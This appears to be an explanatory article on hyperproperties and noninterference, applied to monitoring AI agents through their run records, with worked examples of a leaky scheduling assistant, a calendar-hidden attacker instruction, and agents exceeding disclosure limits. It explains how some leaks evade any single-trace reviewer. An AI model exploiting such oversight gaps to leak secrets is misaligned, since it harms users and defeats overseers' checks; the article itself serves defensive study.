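# Hyperproperties and AI agent harms that no single run reveals

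## What can be judged from the record of one run?

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set of all runs a computer system could produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term in computer security for requirements that nobody can check by looking at runs one at a time. The standard example is noninterference, the requirement that secrets must not affect what outsiders see. Most everyday software requirements are simpler, because someone can read the record of one run and decide whether that run was acceptable.

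The distinction now matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools to read files, run commands, send mail and change database records. Developers check agents largely by reading records of what the agents did, or by giving those records to a program or a second model. What these checks can find depends on the kind of requirement, but for a large and useful class of requirements, one record is enough to tell whether the run complied.

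### Runs, traces and systems

A run is one execution of a system, from its starting input to its end, and a trace is the full record of that run. A trace is written as a sequence of states, s₀s₁s₂…, each reached from the one before it in a single step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that sequences of actions, of program states, or of pairs of the two would all work. The formal definitions mostly use infinite sequences, so a run that ends is represented by repeating its last state forever.

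*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, defines an agent's trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the attempt. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. To check the reservation, a reader needs the record to include the database entry too.

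These logs can be long. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a page of documentation for developers, describes a recorded example in which a main agent handed parts of a job to two subagents. The job took 97 seconds, and its log records 11 model responses, 10 tool calls and 252,468 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Only 2,699 of those tokens were output. The rest were input, much of it presumably context that the models reread before each response. OpenAI's software starts a new trace with each turn, so a conversation with follow-up questions yields several. If a run means the whole conversation, its trace is all of these joined together.

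The theory defines a system as the set of all traces it can produce. A program that doubles a number has one trace for each number. An agent has far more, because its model picks words partly at random, so the same task can go differently on every attempt. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply this definition directly to agents, saying that an agent's behaviours are the tool-call traces it can produce and that one session exposes one of them.

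### Requirements that each trace meets or fails alone

A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails by itself. Clarkson and Schneider define it as a set P of traces, the acceptable ones. A system T satisfies the property exactly when all its traces lie in that set:

T ⊨ P if and only if T ⊆ P.

Access control is a trace property that requires every operation to be consistent with the rights of whoever requested it. Guaranteed service is another, and requires that every request eventually gets a response. A reader can check either property one trace at a time, because whether a trace is acceptable never depends on the other traces. The system satisfies the property exactly when every one of its traces does. So if an agent satisfies a trace property, removing some of its possible behaviours cannot make it violate that property.

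Trace properties divide further. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties from liveness properties because proofs about the two work differently. A safety property "states that something will not happen"; a liveness property requires that something eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, then gave both ideas a precise form. P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is a step i such that

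σ[..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. So the violation shows in a finite beginning of the trace, at a point one can name. It is also irremediable: whatever the system does next, the run stays bad. An agent that deletes a customer's files without permission may restore them from a backup a minute later, and the run still contains an unauthorised deletion. A program that watches the run step by step can catch such a violation as it happens, provided the relevant steps are visible to it. Schneider showed that mechanisms which only watch one run and halt it can enforce nothing except safety properties.

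P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α of a run has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that must send a confirmation after each refund. The agent can still comply while the session is open, so their monitor keeps the obligation pending and records a failure only if the session ends without a confirmation. With a deadline, such as "confirm within three steps", the rule becomes a safety property, because no continuation can satisfy it once the third step has passed without a confirmation.

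Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Someone who reads only complete traces of finished runs has little need to know which part failed, because they can check whether, for example, a required confirmation is in the log.

### No network write after a file read

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples of a trace property is the policy that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. As a set of traces:

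NRW is the set of traces in which no network write occurs at any point after a file read.

Schneider had already used nearly the same rule to illustrate a monitor with two states, which needs only one bit of memory. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", where sending is allowed. The first file read moves it permanently to the state "file read", where it rejects any attempt to send.

Now take an agent whose operator lets it read files in a project folder and post to a status page. Its task is to find out what went wrong with last night's import of orders. Suppose its run goes like this:

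| Step | Action | On the permission list? | Monitor's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts "Looking into it" to the status page (network write) | Yes | No file read |
| 2 | Opens the order file (file read) | Yes | File read |
| 3 | Counts the orders without a price | Yes | File read |
| 4 | Posts "Import finished, 14 prices missing" to the status page (network write) | Yes | Rule broken |

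A guard that checks one action at a time would allow all four steps. Steps 1 and 4 use the same tool and address, so banning posts to stop step 4 would also block step 1. Banning file reads would prevent the agent from completing the task. The violation lies in the order of the steps, with i = 2 and j = 4. If the agent deletes the second post at step 5, the trace still contains that pair.

The rule is crude because step 4 breaks it whatever the message contains, and would break it even if the agent had read nothing sensitive. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that applies a finer rule. In its running example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then runs the upload again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second, although the two commands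 are identical. To tell them apart, it labels each file Public or Sensitive and carries the label along whenever the agent copies something, through any number of intermediate files. The agent can still upload an unrelated public file. A reader can also check this finer rule on a single trace.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a guard gains from remembering earlier actions in a run. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B had a calendar task and a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a guard that kept a running total, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked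 none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the benefit of keeping a total depends a good deal on the agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested a larger set of rules on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. Without supervision, their agent left forbidden tasks undone only 32% of the time. Monitors that tracked the agent's history raised this to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. A second language model that judged each call also reached 98%, but it blocked so much that success on permitted tasks fell to 24%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the monitors and the second model also reach their verdicts in different ways.

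Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, come closer to isolating the effect, but on a much smaller test of 20 scenarios. Their system classified all 20 correctly, and did substantially worse when they removed its rules about combinations of actions and about whether a tool's effects match its declared behaviour. They give the example of network access, which is appropriate for a weather query but becomes unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data.

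Reading the trace also catches things that a check of the final result misses. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded runs that had passed a customer-service benchmark on their outcome. They found that 97–99% of the runs by Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The rule is a formality, but the final state of the database would not show that it had been broken.

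### High data, low data and the reviewer

The labels Sensitive and Public correspond to the older terms high and low. High data is secret, and low data is what an outside observer may supply or see. In Clarkson and Schneider's model, each user has a high or low clearance, and each input or output is also labeled high or low. Pandey and colleagues apply this scheme to agents. The task's declared purpose is a low input, the sensitive context the agent may read along the way is high, and what the agent discloses is the output the observer sees. In the import example, if the order file is confidential and outsiders can read the status page, the file's contents are high and the two posts are low outputs.

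A reviewer sees the whole trace, while an outside observer sees only the low part. The reviewer, which may be a person, a program or a model, reads traces and decides whether to raise an alarm. An alarm about behaviour that meets the requirement is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a version of this kind of review for developers, in which a grader scores the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps.

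A reviewer who sees complete traces one at a time, including the high data, and has unlimited time has everything needed to check a trace property. If an agent copies a password from a file into a public post, the password appears in the log where the agent read it and again where the agent posted it, and the reviewer can point to both lines. If the reviewer misses them, a more careful or more skilled reviewer would have caught the leak.

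Other harms leave no such lines in the log. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but must not let the reasons why the user is busy affect what it offers. Suppose the assistant reads the calendar, finds that the user is busy at nine and free at ten and eleven, and proposes eleven. The user is free then, the message gives no reasons, and the user authorised each step. But the assistant might propose ten when the nine o'clock appointment is an ordinary meeting, and eleven when it is a confidential interview. A colleague who has noticed this pattern can infer that the user has an interview. The log shows that the assistant proposed eleven, but not what it would have proposed if the nine o'clock appointment had been an ordinary meeting. A reviewer who has to judge that faces what Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calls a question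 that the monitor's input cannot contain.

A reviewer could correctly approve every trace such an assistant produces, judging each one alone, while the leak continues. Which harms by AI agents leave every complete trace acceptable?

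## Why can noninterference not be checked on one run?

Every trace can be acceptable on its own despite a leak like the scheduling assistant's, because the leak breaks a requirement about how runs compare with each other. Goguen and Meseguer introduced this requirement, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They were thinking of computers shared by many people, only some of whom may see secrets. Noninterference means that people without access see the same thing on their screens whatever the people with access do.

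### Deleting the secret commands

Goguen and Meseguer model the computer as a state machine. Each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and each state determines what every user sees. The machine is deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always produce the same outputs.

Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Let purge(w) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command by a high user. The high users do not interfere with the low users exactly when

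out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) for every sequence w and every low user u,

where out(w, u) is what u sees after w.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose Alice has a high clearance and Bob a low one. Alice creates a file called F, and then Bob asks the computer whether F exists. If we delete Alice's command, the computer answers no. Noninterference therefore requires it to answer no in the original run too, even though F exists. Bob's log contains only his question and the computer's answer. To judge whether that answer was acceptable, we also need to know what the computer would have answered in a different run, where Alice did nothing.

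Later work often states the requirement as a comparison between any two runs, as Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, do. For all traces t and t′ of the system:

if lowin(t) = lowin(t′), then lowout(t) = lowout(t′).

Noninterference requires runs with the same low inputs to have the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs are. For Goguen and Meseguer's machines, this two-run form is equivalent to requiring that deleting the high commands from a sequence never changes what low users see. If deletion never changes their view, two sequences with the same low commands must look the same to them, because deleting the high commands turns both into the same sequence. In the other direction, a sequence w and purge(w), which is w without its high commands, have the same low commands, so the two-run form requires them to have the same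 low outputs.

The two-run form also applies to secrets that nobody enters as a command. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, distinguishes hiding that a secret event occurred from protecting a secret value already in memory. An agent that reads a confidential file is closer to the second case. If the reason for a calendar entry is secret, one can ask what the agent would have done had the reason been different, even though nobody can delete the reason and leave the entry otherwise intact.

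Comparing final outputs assumes that both runs finish. A program could also leak by halting for some secrets and running forever for others. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, follow the common practice of ignoring this leak because it reveals only about one bit on average. Stricter versions of noninterference forbid this leak.

### Sets of acceptable systems

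A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. Clarkson and Schneider, who first presented their theory in 2008, define a hyperproperty as a set of acceptable systems. Since a system is itself a set of traces, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and

T ⊨ H if and only if T ∈ H.

Unlike the condition T ⊆ P for trace properties, this one is about T as a whole.

Before the term "hyperproperty" existed, McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, described confidentiality requirements as "sets of trace sets" rather than sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies in this way. They added the general theory, which also covers requirements outside security, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether one slow run is tolerable under that limit depends on how fast the others are.

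Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift and write [P]. It contains every system whose traces all lie in P:

[P] = {T : T ⊆ P}.

So hyperproperties include ordinary trace properties too. The interesting ones are those that are not the lift of any trace property, because no set of acceptable traces can define them.

A very small case shows the difference. Suppose there are only two possible traces. In trace a, the low input is 5, the secret is 0 and the low output is 5. In trace b, the low input is again 5, but the secret is 1 and the low output is 6. These traces can make up three systems: {a}, {b} and {a, b}. A trace property has to classify a and b separately, which leaves four options:

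| Traces that P accepts | Systems that satisfy P |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| a only | {a} |
| b only | {b} |
| a and b | {a}, {b} and {a, b} |

Noninterference accepts the systems {a} and {b}, since neither has two runs that disagree, but it rejects {a, b}, where the low output reveals the secret. No row of the table has this combination, because a check that judges each run separately and accepts both a and b must also accept {a, b}.

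### A system with one trace always passes

The same argument works for any number of traces:

1. Suppose some trace property P is equivalent to noninterference, so that a system satisfies noninterference exactly when all its traces lie in P.
2. Take any trace t, and consider the system {t}, which can produce nothing else. The only comparison to make is between t and itself, and t has the same low outputs as itself. So {t} satisfies noninterference.
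3. By step 1, t lies in P.
4. Since t could have been any trace, P contains every trace.
5. Every system then has all its traces in P, so every system satisfies noninterference.
6. But {a, b} does not satisfy it. So there is no such P.

Pandey and colleagues call step 2 the singleton fact and base their results about AI agents on it. Goguen and Meseguer's original form of noninterference needs a slightly different argument, because if a system's only trace contains high commands, the system has no purged run to compare it with. For this form, Clarkson and Schneider argue that a trace is acceptable only if the system also contains a matching trace without the high commands.

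The proof doesn't depend on agents with only one trace, like the one in step 2, being common. A test that looks only at t has to give the same verdict whichever system produced t, and harmless systems can produce the same traces as leaky ones. For example, an assistant that always offers the last free slot will offer eleven o'clock on the day of a confidential interview, just as the leaky scheduling assistant does. The trace is half of the evidence that the scheduling assistant leaks, but it isn't evidence that the other assistant does.

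### The scheduling assistant and what it may reveal

Pandey and colleagues describe the assistant's leak with a pair of runs:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Task (low) | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy (high) | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Actions | Read calendar, work out free slots, send proposal | Read calendar, work out free slots, send proposal |
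| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Noninterference as it stands is too strict for this assistant. If the whole calendar is secret, the offer must not depend on it, but an assistant that ignored the calendar would be useless. In a third run, c, the user is busy at ten and the assistant offers eleven. Runs a and c have the same low input and different outputs, so together they violate noninterference, although the assistant did what the user wanted.

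The solution is declassification, a rule that states which part of the secret data may influence the output. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that some systems would be of no practical use without it. For example, a statistics office may publish the average salary while keeping each person's salary secret. A login page that rejects a guess also reveals that the guess is not the password.

They also show how to write such a rule as a comparison of runs. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else about it. Let s(n) be the program's public output when the secret is n. The program complies if, for all m and n,

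m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies s(m) = s(n).

We assume the observer already knows whether the number is odd or even, and require that they learn nothing more. A program that prints "odd" or "even" passes. A program that prints the remainder after division by 4 fails, because 1 and 3 are both odd but give different outputs.

Pandey and colleagues use the same form for what they call the purpose condition, the requirement that an agent's disclosures depend only on information that its purpose authorises it to use. Write low(t) for the declared purpose and other low inputs, hi(t) for the sensitive context that the agent may read, and obs(t) for what it discloses. The condition has two further functions. D picks out the part of the sensitive context that may influence the output, and α picks out the features of the output that count. For all traces t and t′ of the agent:

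if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

For the scheduling assistant, D keeps whether each slot is free or busy and drops the reasons. α keeps the slots the assistant offers, the recipient, the level of detail, and any reason or label in the message. It ignores any other wording, since otherwise two messages offering the same slots in different words would count as a leak.

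The condition now allows the outputs of runs a and c to differ, because different slots are free and D gives different results. Runs a and b violate the condition, because the task and the result of D are the same but the assistant offers different slots. This is a violation whether the assistant chose eleven because it followed an instruction that an attacker hid in the calendar or because it has an odd way of breaking ties between free slots. In both cases, the reason for the busy slot has influenced the offer.

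D and α determine how strict the condition is. If D discards everything, all secrets count as alike, and the condition is again noninterference for the features that α keeps. If D keeps everything, the agent may use the reasons however it likes. If α ignores every feature of the output, every agent complies. Pandey and colleagues prove that the purpose condition is not a trace property exactly when two traces could agree on low and on D but differ in α. If no such traces are possible, every agent satisfies the condition.

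Choosing D well can take a lot of judgement, and a reasonable-looking choice can release far more than its author intended. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that may release the hash of a password, a scrambled code computed from it. If no other password has the same hash, D distinguishes this password from all others, and the program may publish the password itself without violating the condition. In another of their examples, a rule lets a shop release up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase but doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them learns the whole number after a few purchases.

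### When the same inputs can give different outputs

Comparing two runs works well when the system is deterministic, because any difference in output must then come from a difference in input. Language models, however, choose their words partly at random. Suppose an assistant never reads the reasons in the calendar and tosses a fair coin to choose between offering ten and eleven o'clock. Two runs with the same task and free slots can then produce different offers. Such a pair violates the purpose condition, even though the offers contain no information about the reasons.

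One way to permit such randomness is to ask which outputs are possible, and to require that the secret make no difference to the answer. McCullough's generalized noninterference does this. In McLean's formulation, for any two traces t₁ and t₂ of the system there must be a third trace t₃, also of the system, with

the high inputs of t₁, and the low inputs and low outputs of t₂.

So whatever a low observer sees is compatible with every secret that could have occurred. In the calendar example, the free slots are public and the reason for the busy slot is the only secret. The coin-tossing assistant passes because it can offer either slot whatever the reason is. The leaky assistant fails because it never offers ten when there is an interview. If t₁ is a run with an interview and t₂ is a run in which it offers ten, t₃ would have to be a run with both, and no such run exists.

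Macedo and Pacheco show the difference in a model of a scientific conference. Reviewers recommend that the editor accept an article, reject it or ask for major changes, and the editor then decides. One reviewer is the low observer, who is allowed to see reviews and decisions only for the articles they are reviewing. Macedo and Pacheco used a computer to check three kinds of editor on small cases, such as conferences with up to three reviewers and three articles.

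| How the editor decides on an article | Two-run noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the most favourable recommendation for it | Holds | Holds |
| Picks any of the recommendations for it | Fails | Holds |
| Picks any of the recommendations for all articles | Fails | Fails |

The editor in the second row may see one recommendation to accept and one to ask for major changes, and follow a different one in each run. This breaks the two-run form, but the choice doesn't depend on the secret reviews. The editor in the third row does leak information about them. If all the reviews of the observer's article are favourable and the editor rejects it anyway, the observer can conclude that someone recommended rejecting another article. No run combines this rejection with secret reviews that are all favourable, so t₃ is missing.

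Generalized noninterference is one of several such requirements, which McLean ordered by strength. The strongest, separability, requires that every complete high behaviour, including the high outputs, can occur together with every low behaviour. McLean considers it close to ideal, but it also forbids low events from influencing high ones. A system that recorded low users' actions in an audit file and sent the file out on a high channel would violate it. Generalized noninterference permits the audit file because it does not constrain the high outputs of t₃. Noce (2014), in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, argues that a definition for nondeterministic systems should be at least as strong as Goguen and Meseguer's when applied to deterministic ones, and proves that McCullough's version is weaker than Noce's own.

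### Removing behaviours can create a leak

Generalized noninterference has a weakness that no trace property shares. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate it with a system that has a secret bit h and chooses freely between three actions, which are to output 0, to output 1 or to output h. An observer who sees a 1 learns nothing about h from the fact that 1 was possible, because it is possible for both values of h. Now remove the first two actions:

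| | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0, 1 or h | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Always outputs h | 0 | 1 |

The first system could do everything the second does, but the second reveals the secret every time. Computer scientists call the removal of possible behaviours refinement. Programmers routinely do this when they settle choices that a specification leaves open. If the specification satisfies a trace property, the property still holds however they settle those choices.

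The calendar example has the same problem. The leaky assistant is a refinement of the coin-tossing one, since the coin could have produced every offer that the leaky assistant makes. Suppose an operator specifies only that the assistant should offer a free slot, and checks that this permits either free slot regardless of why the busy slot is taken. The specification satisfies generalized noninterference, but a developer can still build the leaky assistant and meet the specification in every run.

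McLean uses refinement for a different proof that such requirements are not trace properties. A system that can produce every possible trace complies, because any low behaviour can occur with any high behaviour. If the requirement were a set P of traces, P would therefore contain all of them. A refinement that keeps only the traces in which each high input is repeated as the next low output would then also satisfy P, even though it leaks every high input. McLean separates this result from the fact that refinement can break a requirement, which is a problem for people who build systems from specifications. The result that the requirement is not a set of traces is more fundamental, because it means that nobody can even state the requirement in the older theory.

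Observational determinism avoids the refinement problem by going back to comparing two runs. Zdancewic and Myers trace the idea to McLean and to Roscoe. It requires a system to look deterministic to the low observer, even if it makes random choices internally. In Clarkson and Schneider's notation, for all traces t and t′ of the system,

if t[0] =L t′[0], then t ≈L t′,

where t[0] is the first state of t, =L means that a low observer cannot tell the two states apart, and ≈L means the same for whole traces. An assistant may read calendar entries in a random order, for example, if the order never affects what outsiders see. Removing traces cannot break this requirement, because if every pair of runs agrees, the pairs that remain after the removal agree too. It is still not a trace property, since a system with one trace always satisfies it.

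This requirement also rejects the coin-tossing assistant, which leaks nothing. Zdancewic and Myers defend this strictness with a program in which two parts run at the same time. One sets a public variable to true and the other sets it to false, so the final value depends on which part acts last. The program never mentions a secret, but another program on the same computer may use the same cache in a way that depends on one, and this can influence which part acts last. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind. A choice that looks random in the code may therefore not be random when the program runs. For this reason, Zdancewic and Myers require a program to fix the order of any two accesses to the same memory location if at least one of them changes it. Parts that write to different locations can still run in any order.

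For agents built on language models, it may be more practical to keep the randomness and look at probabilities. Another program by Zdancewic and Myers shows why checking which outcomes are possible is not enough. Three parts of the program run at the same time. One sets a public variable to true, one sets it to false, and one sets it to the secret value h. The variable can end up true or false whatever h is. But if each part is equally likely to act last, the variable ends up equal to h two times out of three, because two of the three parts set it to that value.

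Probabilistic noninterference rules this out. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, two starting states that look the same to the low observer must give every low trace the same probability. Pandey and colleagues adapt the idea to agents and regard it as the realistic target for them. Once the low inputs and D(hi) are fixed, the relevant features of the output must be statistically independent of the rest of the secret context. The requirements give different verdicts on four versions of the scheduling assistant, all of which have ten and eleven free:

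| How the assistant chooses | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers ten | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tosses a fair coin | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Offers ten in 90% of runs with an ordinary meeting and 10% of runs with an interview | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Offers ten if there is an ordinary meeting and eleven if there is an interview | Fails | Fails | Fails |

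The third assistant is the biggest problem for generalized noninterference. If a colleague thinks an interview and an ordinary meeting are equally likely, and is then offered eleven, the colleague can be 90% sure that there is an interview. Generalized noninterference permits this because both offers remain possible in both situations.

The requirements also differ in the evidence needed to prove a violation. Two runs of the fourth assistant are enough to show that it breaks observational determinism. No number of observed runs can show that it breaks generalized noninterference, because that requires proving that it would never offer ten when there is an interview.

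## How many runs does it take to show a violation?

Clarkson and Schneider explain why observed runs can prove a violation of observational determinism but not of generalized noninterference. They extend the ideas of safety and liveness from single traces to whole systems, and imagine an observer who can watch a system run, stop it at any time and start it again. However long the observer continues, the result is a finite set of finite traces, which can prove violations of only some requirements.

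### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

Write M for a finite set of finite traces, and write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace of the system T. In other words, someone watching T could have observed M. A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if, for every system T outside H, there is an M with M ≤ T such that

T′ ∉ H for every system T′ with M ≤ T′.

This extends the definition of a safety property by using a set of partial runs as evidence of a violation, instead of one partial run. The evidence stays conclusive however those runs continue and whatever other runs the system has.

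A hyperproperty is k-safety if it is hypersafety and a set M of at most k traces is always enough to show a violation. The 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of ordinary safety properties, such as the rule against writing to the network after reading a file.

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if, for every M, some system T′ with M ≤ T′ satisfies H. Whatever the observer has seen, the system may still satisfy H, so no finite set of runs can prove a violation. Only the trivial hyperproperty, which every system satisfies, is both hypersafety and hyperliveness.

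Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness property. Their example is a medical system that must keep patients' records confidential and eventually notify patients when someone opens their records. Confidentiality is hypersafety if it means observational determinism, and the duty to notify is hyperliveness.

One can split any hyperproperty H in this way:

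1. Let S contain every system T for which each finite observation of T could also have come from some system in H.
2. Let L contain all systems in H and all systems outside S.
3. Every system in H is in both S and L, and no other system is in both. So H = S ∩ L.
4. A system outside S has an observation that no system in H could produce. Any other system with this observation is outside S too, so S is hypersafety.
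5. Any observation fits either some system in H or only systems outside S. L contains all of these, so L is hyperliveness.

### Violations that take two runs, or many

Observational determinism is a 2-safety property, so two traces that together break the rule are enough to show a violation. A single trace is never enough, because a system with only one trace always complies.

Two finite traces are enough only because this version of the requirement ignores leaks through whether a program halts. A stricter version forbids those leaks too. Suppose an observer has seen one run finish while another has been going for an hour. The second run might still finish a minute later with the same output, so the observer can't yet show a violation of the stricter version, which is therefore not hypersafety. It isn't hyperliveness either, because two finished runs with different outputs do show a violation.

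Other violations take more than two runs to show. Suppose a system protects a secret by splitting it into k shares, so that only someone with all k can recover it. To split the digit 7 into three shares, the system could pick two digits at random, such as 4 and 9, and choose the third so that the sum ends in 7. The third share is then 4, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Someone with only two of the shares learns nothing about the secret, because the missing share could be any digit.

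Clarkson and Schneider consider the requirement that a system must not output all k shares across all its runs. If each run outputs one share, it takes k runs to prove a violation. Any smaller set of runs lacks at least one share, so a system that could produce only those runs would comply. With three shares, a reviewer could compare every pair of runs and find none that breaks the requirement.

A broader requirement covers every k by saying that a system must not output all of its shares, however many it uses. Each violation still has a finite proof, because a violating system uses some particular number of shares. But no fixed number of runs is enough for all systems. For example, 1,000 runs can't show a violation by a system that outputs 1,001 shares, one per run. So the broader requirement is hypersafety, but not k-safety for any k.

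### Violations that an unseen run could repair

A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperliveness property. Suppose the limit is one second, and an observer has recorded 100 responses that took ten seconds each. If the system also has a run with 1,000 responses of a tenth of a second each, the 1,100 responses take 1,100 seconds in total, an average of one second. The observer can't rule out such a run by watching others. A limit on each response would be a safety property, which a single slow response violates.

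Generalized noninterference has the same problem. The leaky scheduling assistant could always offer ten despite an interview on its next run, and that run would clear it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing traces from a system never breaks a hypersafety requirement. Removing traces can break generalized noninterference, so generalized noninterference is not hypersafety. They also show that it is hyperliveness, because one can always add the missing combinations to a finite set of runs.

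Proving a violation of generalized noninterference therefore requires knowing what the system cannot do, which someone might learn by reading its code. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives rules for such proofs. One of its example programs adds an arbitrary whole number to a secret number and outputs the sum. Because the added number has no limits, any secret could produce any output, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference.

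If the added number instead lies between 0 and 9, an output of 20 rules out a secret of 5, so the program violates the requirement. The line of code that limits the added number proves that a secret of 5 can't produce 20. A million test runs with that secret wouldn't prove this, even if none gave an output above 14.

Runs can still confirm some hyperliveness requirements. For example, two runs are enough to confirm that an assistant can offer both ten and eleven. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) defines a requirement as k-observable if at most k finite traces can always confirm it when it holds. Neither generalized noninterference nor the limit on average response time is k-observable, because an unseen run could break the requirement. An unseen run could also repair it, so a finite set of runs can prove neither compliance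 nor violation.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference forbids small leaks as well as large ones. It rejects both a login page that reveals only whether a guess is correct and a program that prints the password. Declassification relaxes this by stating which part of a secret may influence the output. Another option is to limit how much information gets out.

Yasuoka and Terauchi illustrate this with two deterministic programs. The two-bit secret is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. One program, a password checker, compares the secret with the guess 01 and outputs whether they match. The other prints the secret.

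Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a value x, using the probability p(x) of each possibility:

uncertainty = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Shannon leakage is the uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. With four equally likely secrets, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The checker finds a match with probability 1/4, and then no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three secrets remain, and the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The average afterwards is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the checker leaks 0.81 bits. Printing the secret leaves no uncertainty, so it leaks all 2 bits.

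Min-entropy leakage is about an attacker who gets one guess. Let V be the probability that the attacker's best guess is right. The leakage is

log₂(V after seeing the output / V before).

Before the checker runs, V is 1/4. Afterwards, the attacker is certain if there was a match, and otherwise has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. So V rises to 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. V has doubled, which is a leak of 1 bit.

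| | Password checker | Program that prints the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 2 | 4 |
| Average uncertainty left | 1.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Shannon leakage | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | 1/2 | 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The two measures can disagree much more than this. Course slides in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) include an example, shown here for a 64-bit secret. One program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. A second program always outputs the last nine bits. Shannon leakage is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second looks worse even though it is safer. After seeing the output, an attacker can guess the secret about one time in eight with the first program, but only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second. Min-entropy leakage is about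 61 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second, which matches the danger better.

Min-entropy has limits too. A program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret also leaks 61 bits by this measure. According to lecture slides from École Polytechnique, min-entropy assumes that an attacker benefits only from guessing the exact secret in one try. It can be a poor guide if part of the secret is valuable on its own or if the attacker can keep guessing.

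### Proving a leak of more than q bits

For deterministic programs with equally likely secrets, there is a simple way to calculate min-entropy leakage. After seeing an output, the attacker picks any secret that produces it. This guess is right for exactly one secret per possible output, so V rises from 1/(number of secrets) to (number of outputs)/(number of secrets). The leakage is therefore

log₂(number of possible outputs).

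A program leaks at most q bits exactly when it has at most 2^q possible outputs. To prove that it leaks more, one needs runs with more than 2^q different outputs. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that for any fixed q, the requirement is k-safety for

k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1,

where ⌊2^q⌋ is 2^q rounded down. No smaller k works, because a program could have only the outputs already seen and meet the limit.

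The consequences are easiest to see with a secret nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values and so contains about 29.9 bits:

| Limit q, in bits | Runs needed to prove a violation | Highest chance of guessing the number if the program meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 3 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,025 | About 1 in a million |
| 29 | 536,870,913 | About 54% |

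With q = 0, the requirement is noninterference, and two runs are enough to show a violation. A limit of 10 bits would allow a program to reveal three of the nine digits, since three digits have only 1,000 possible values. If a program prints the whole number, two runs can prove that it leaks something, but proving from runs alone that it leaks more than 29 bits would require trying more than half of all possible numbers.

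The number of runs needed doubles with each additional bit. If the requirement must cover every possible q, no fixed number of runs is enough, as is also true when a secret can be split into any number of shares.

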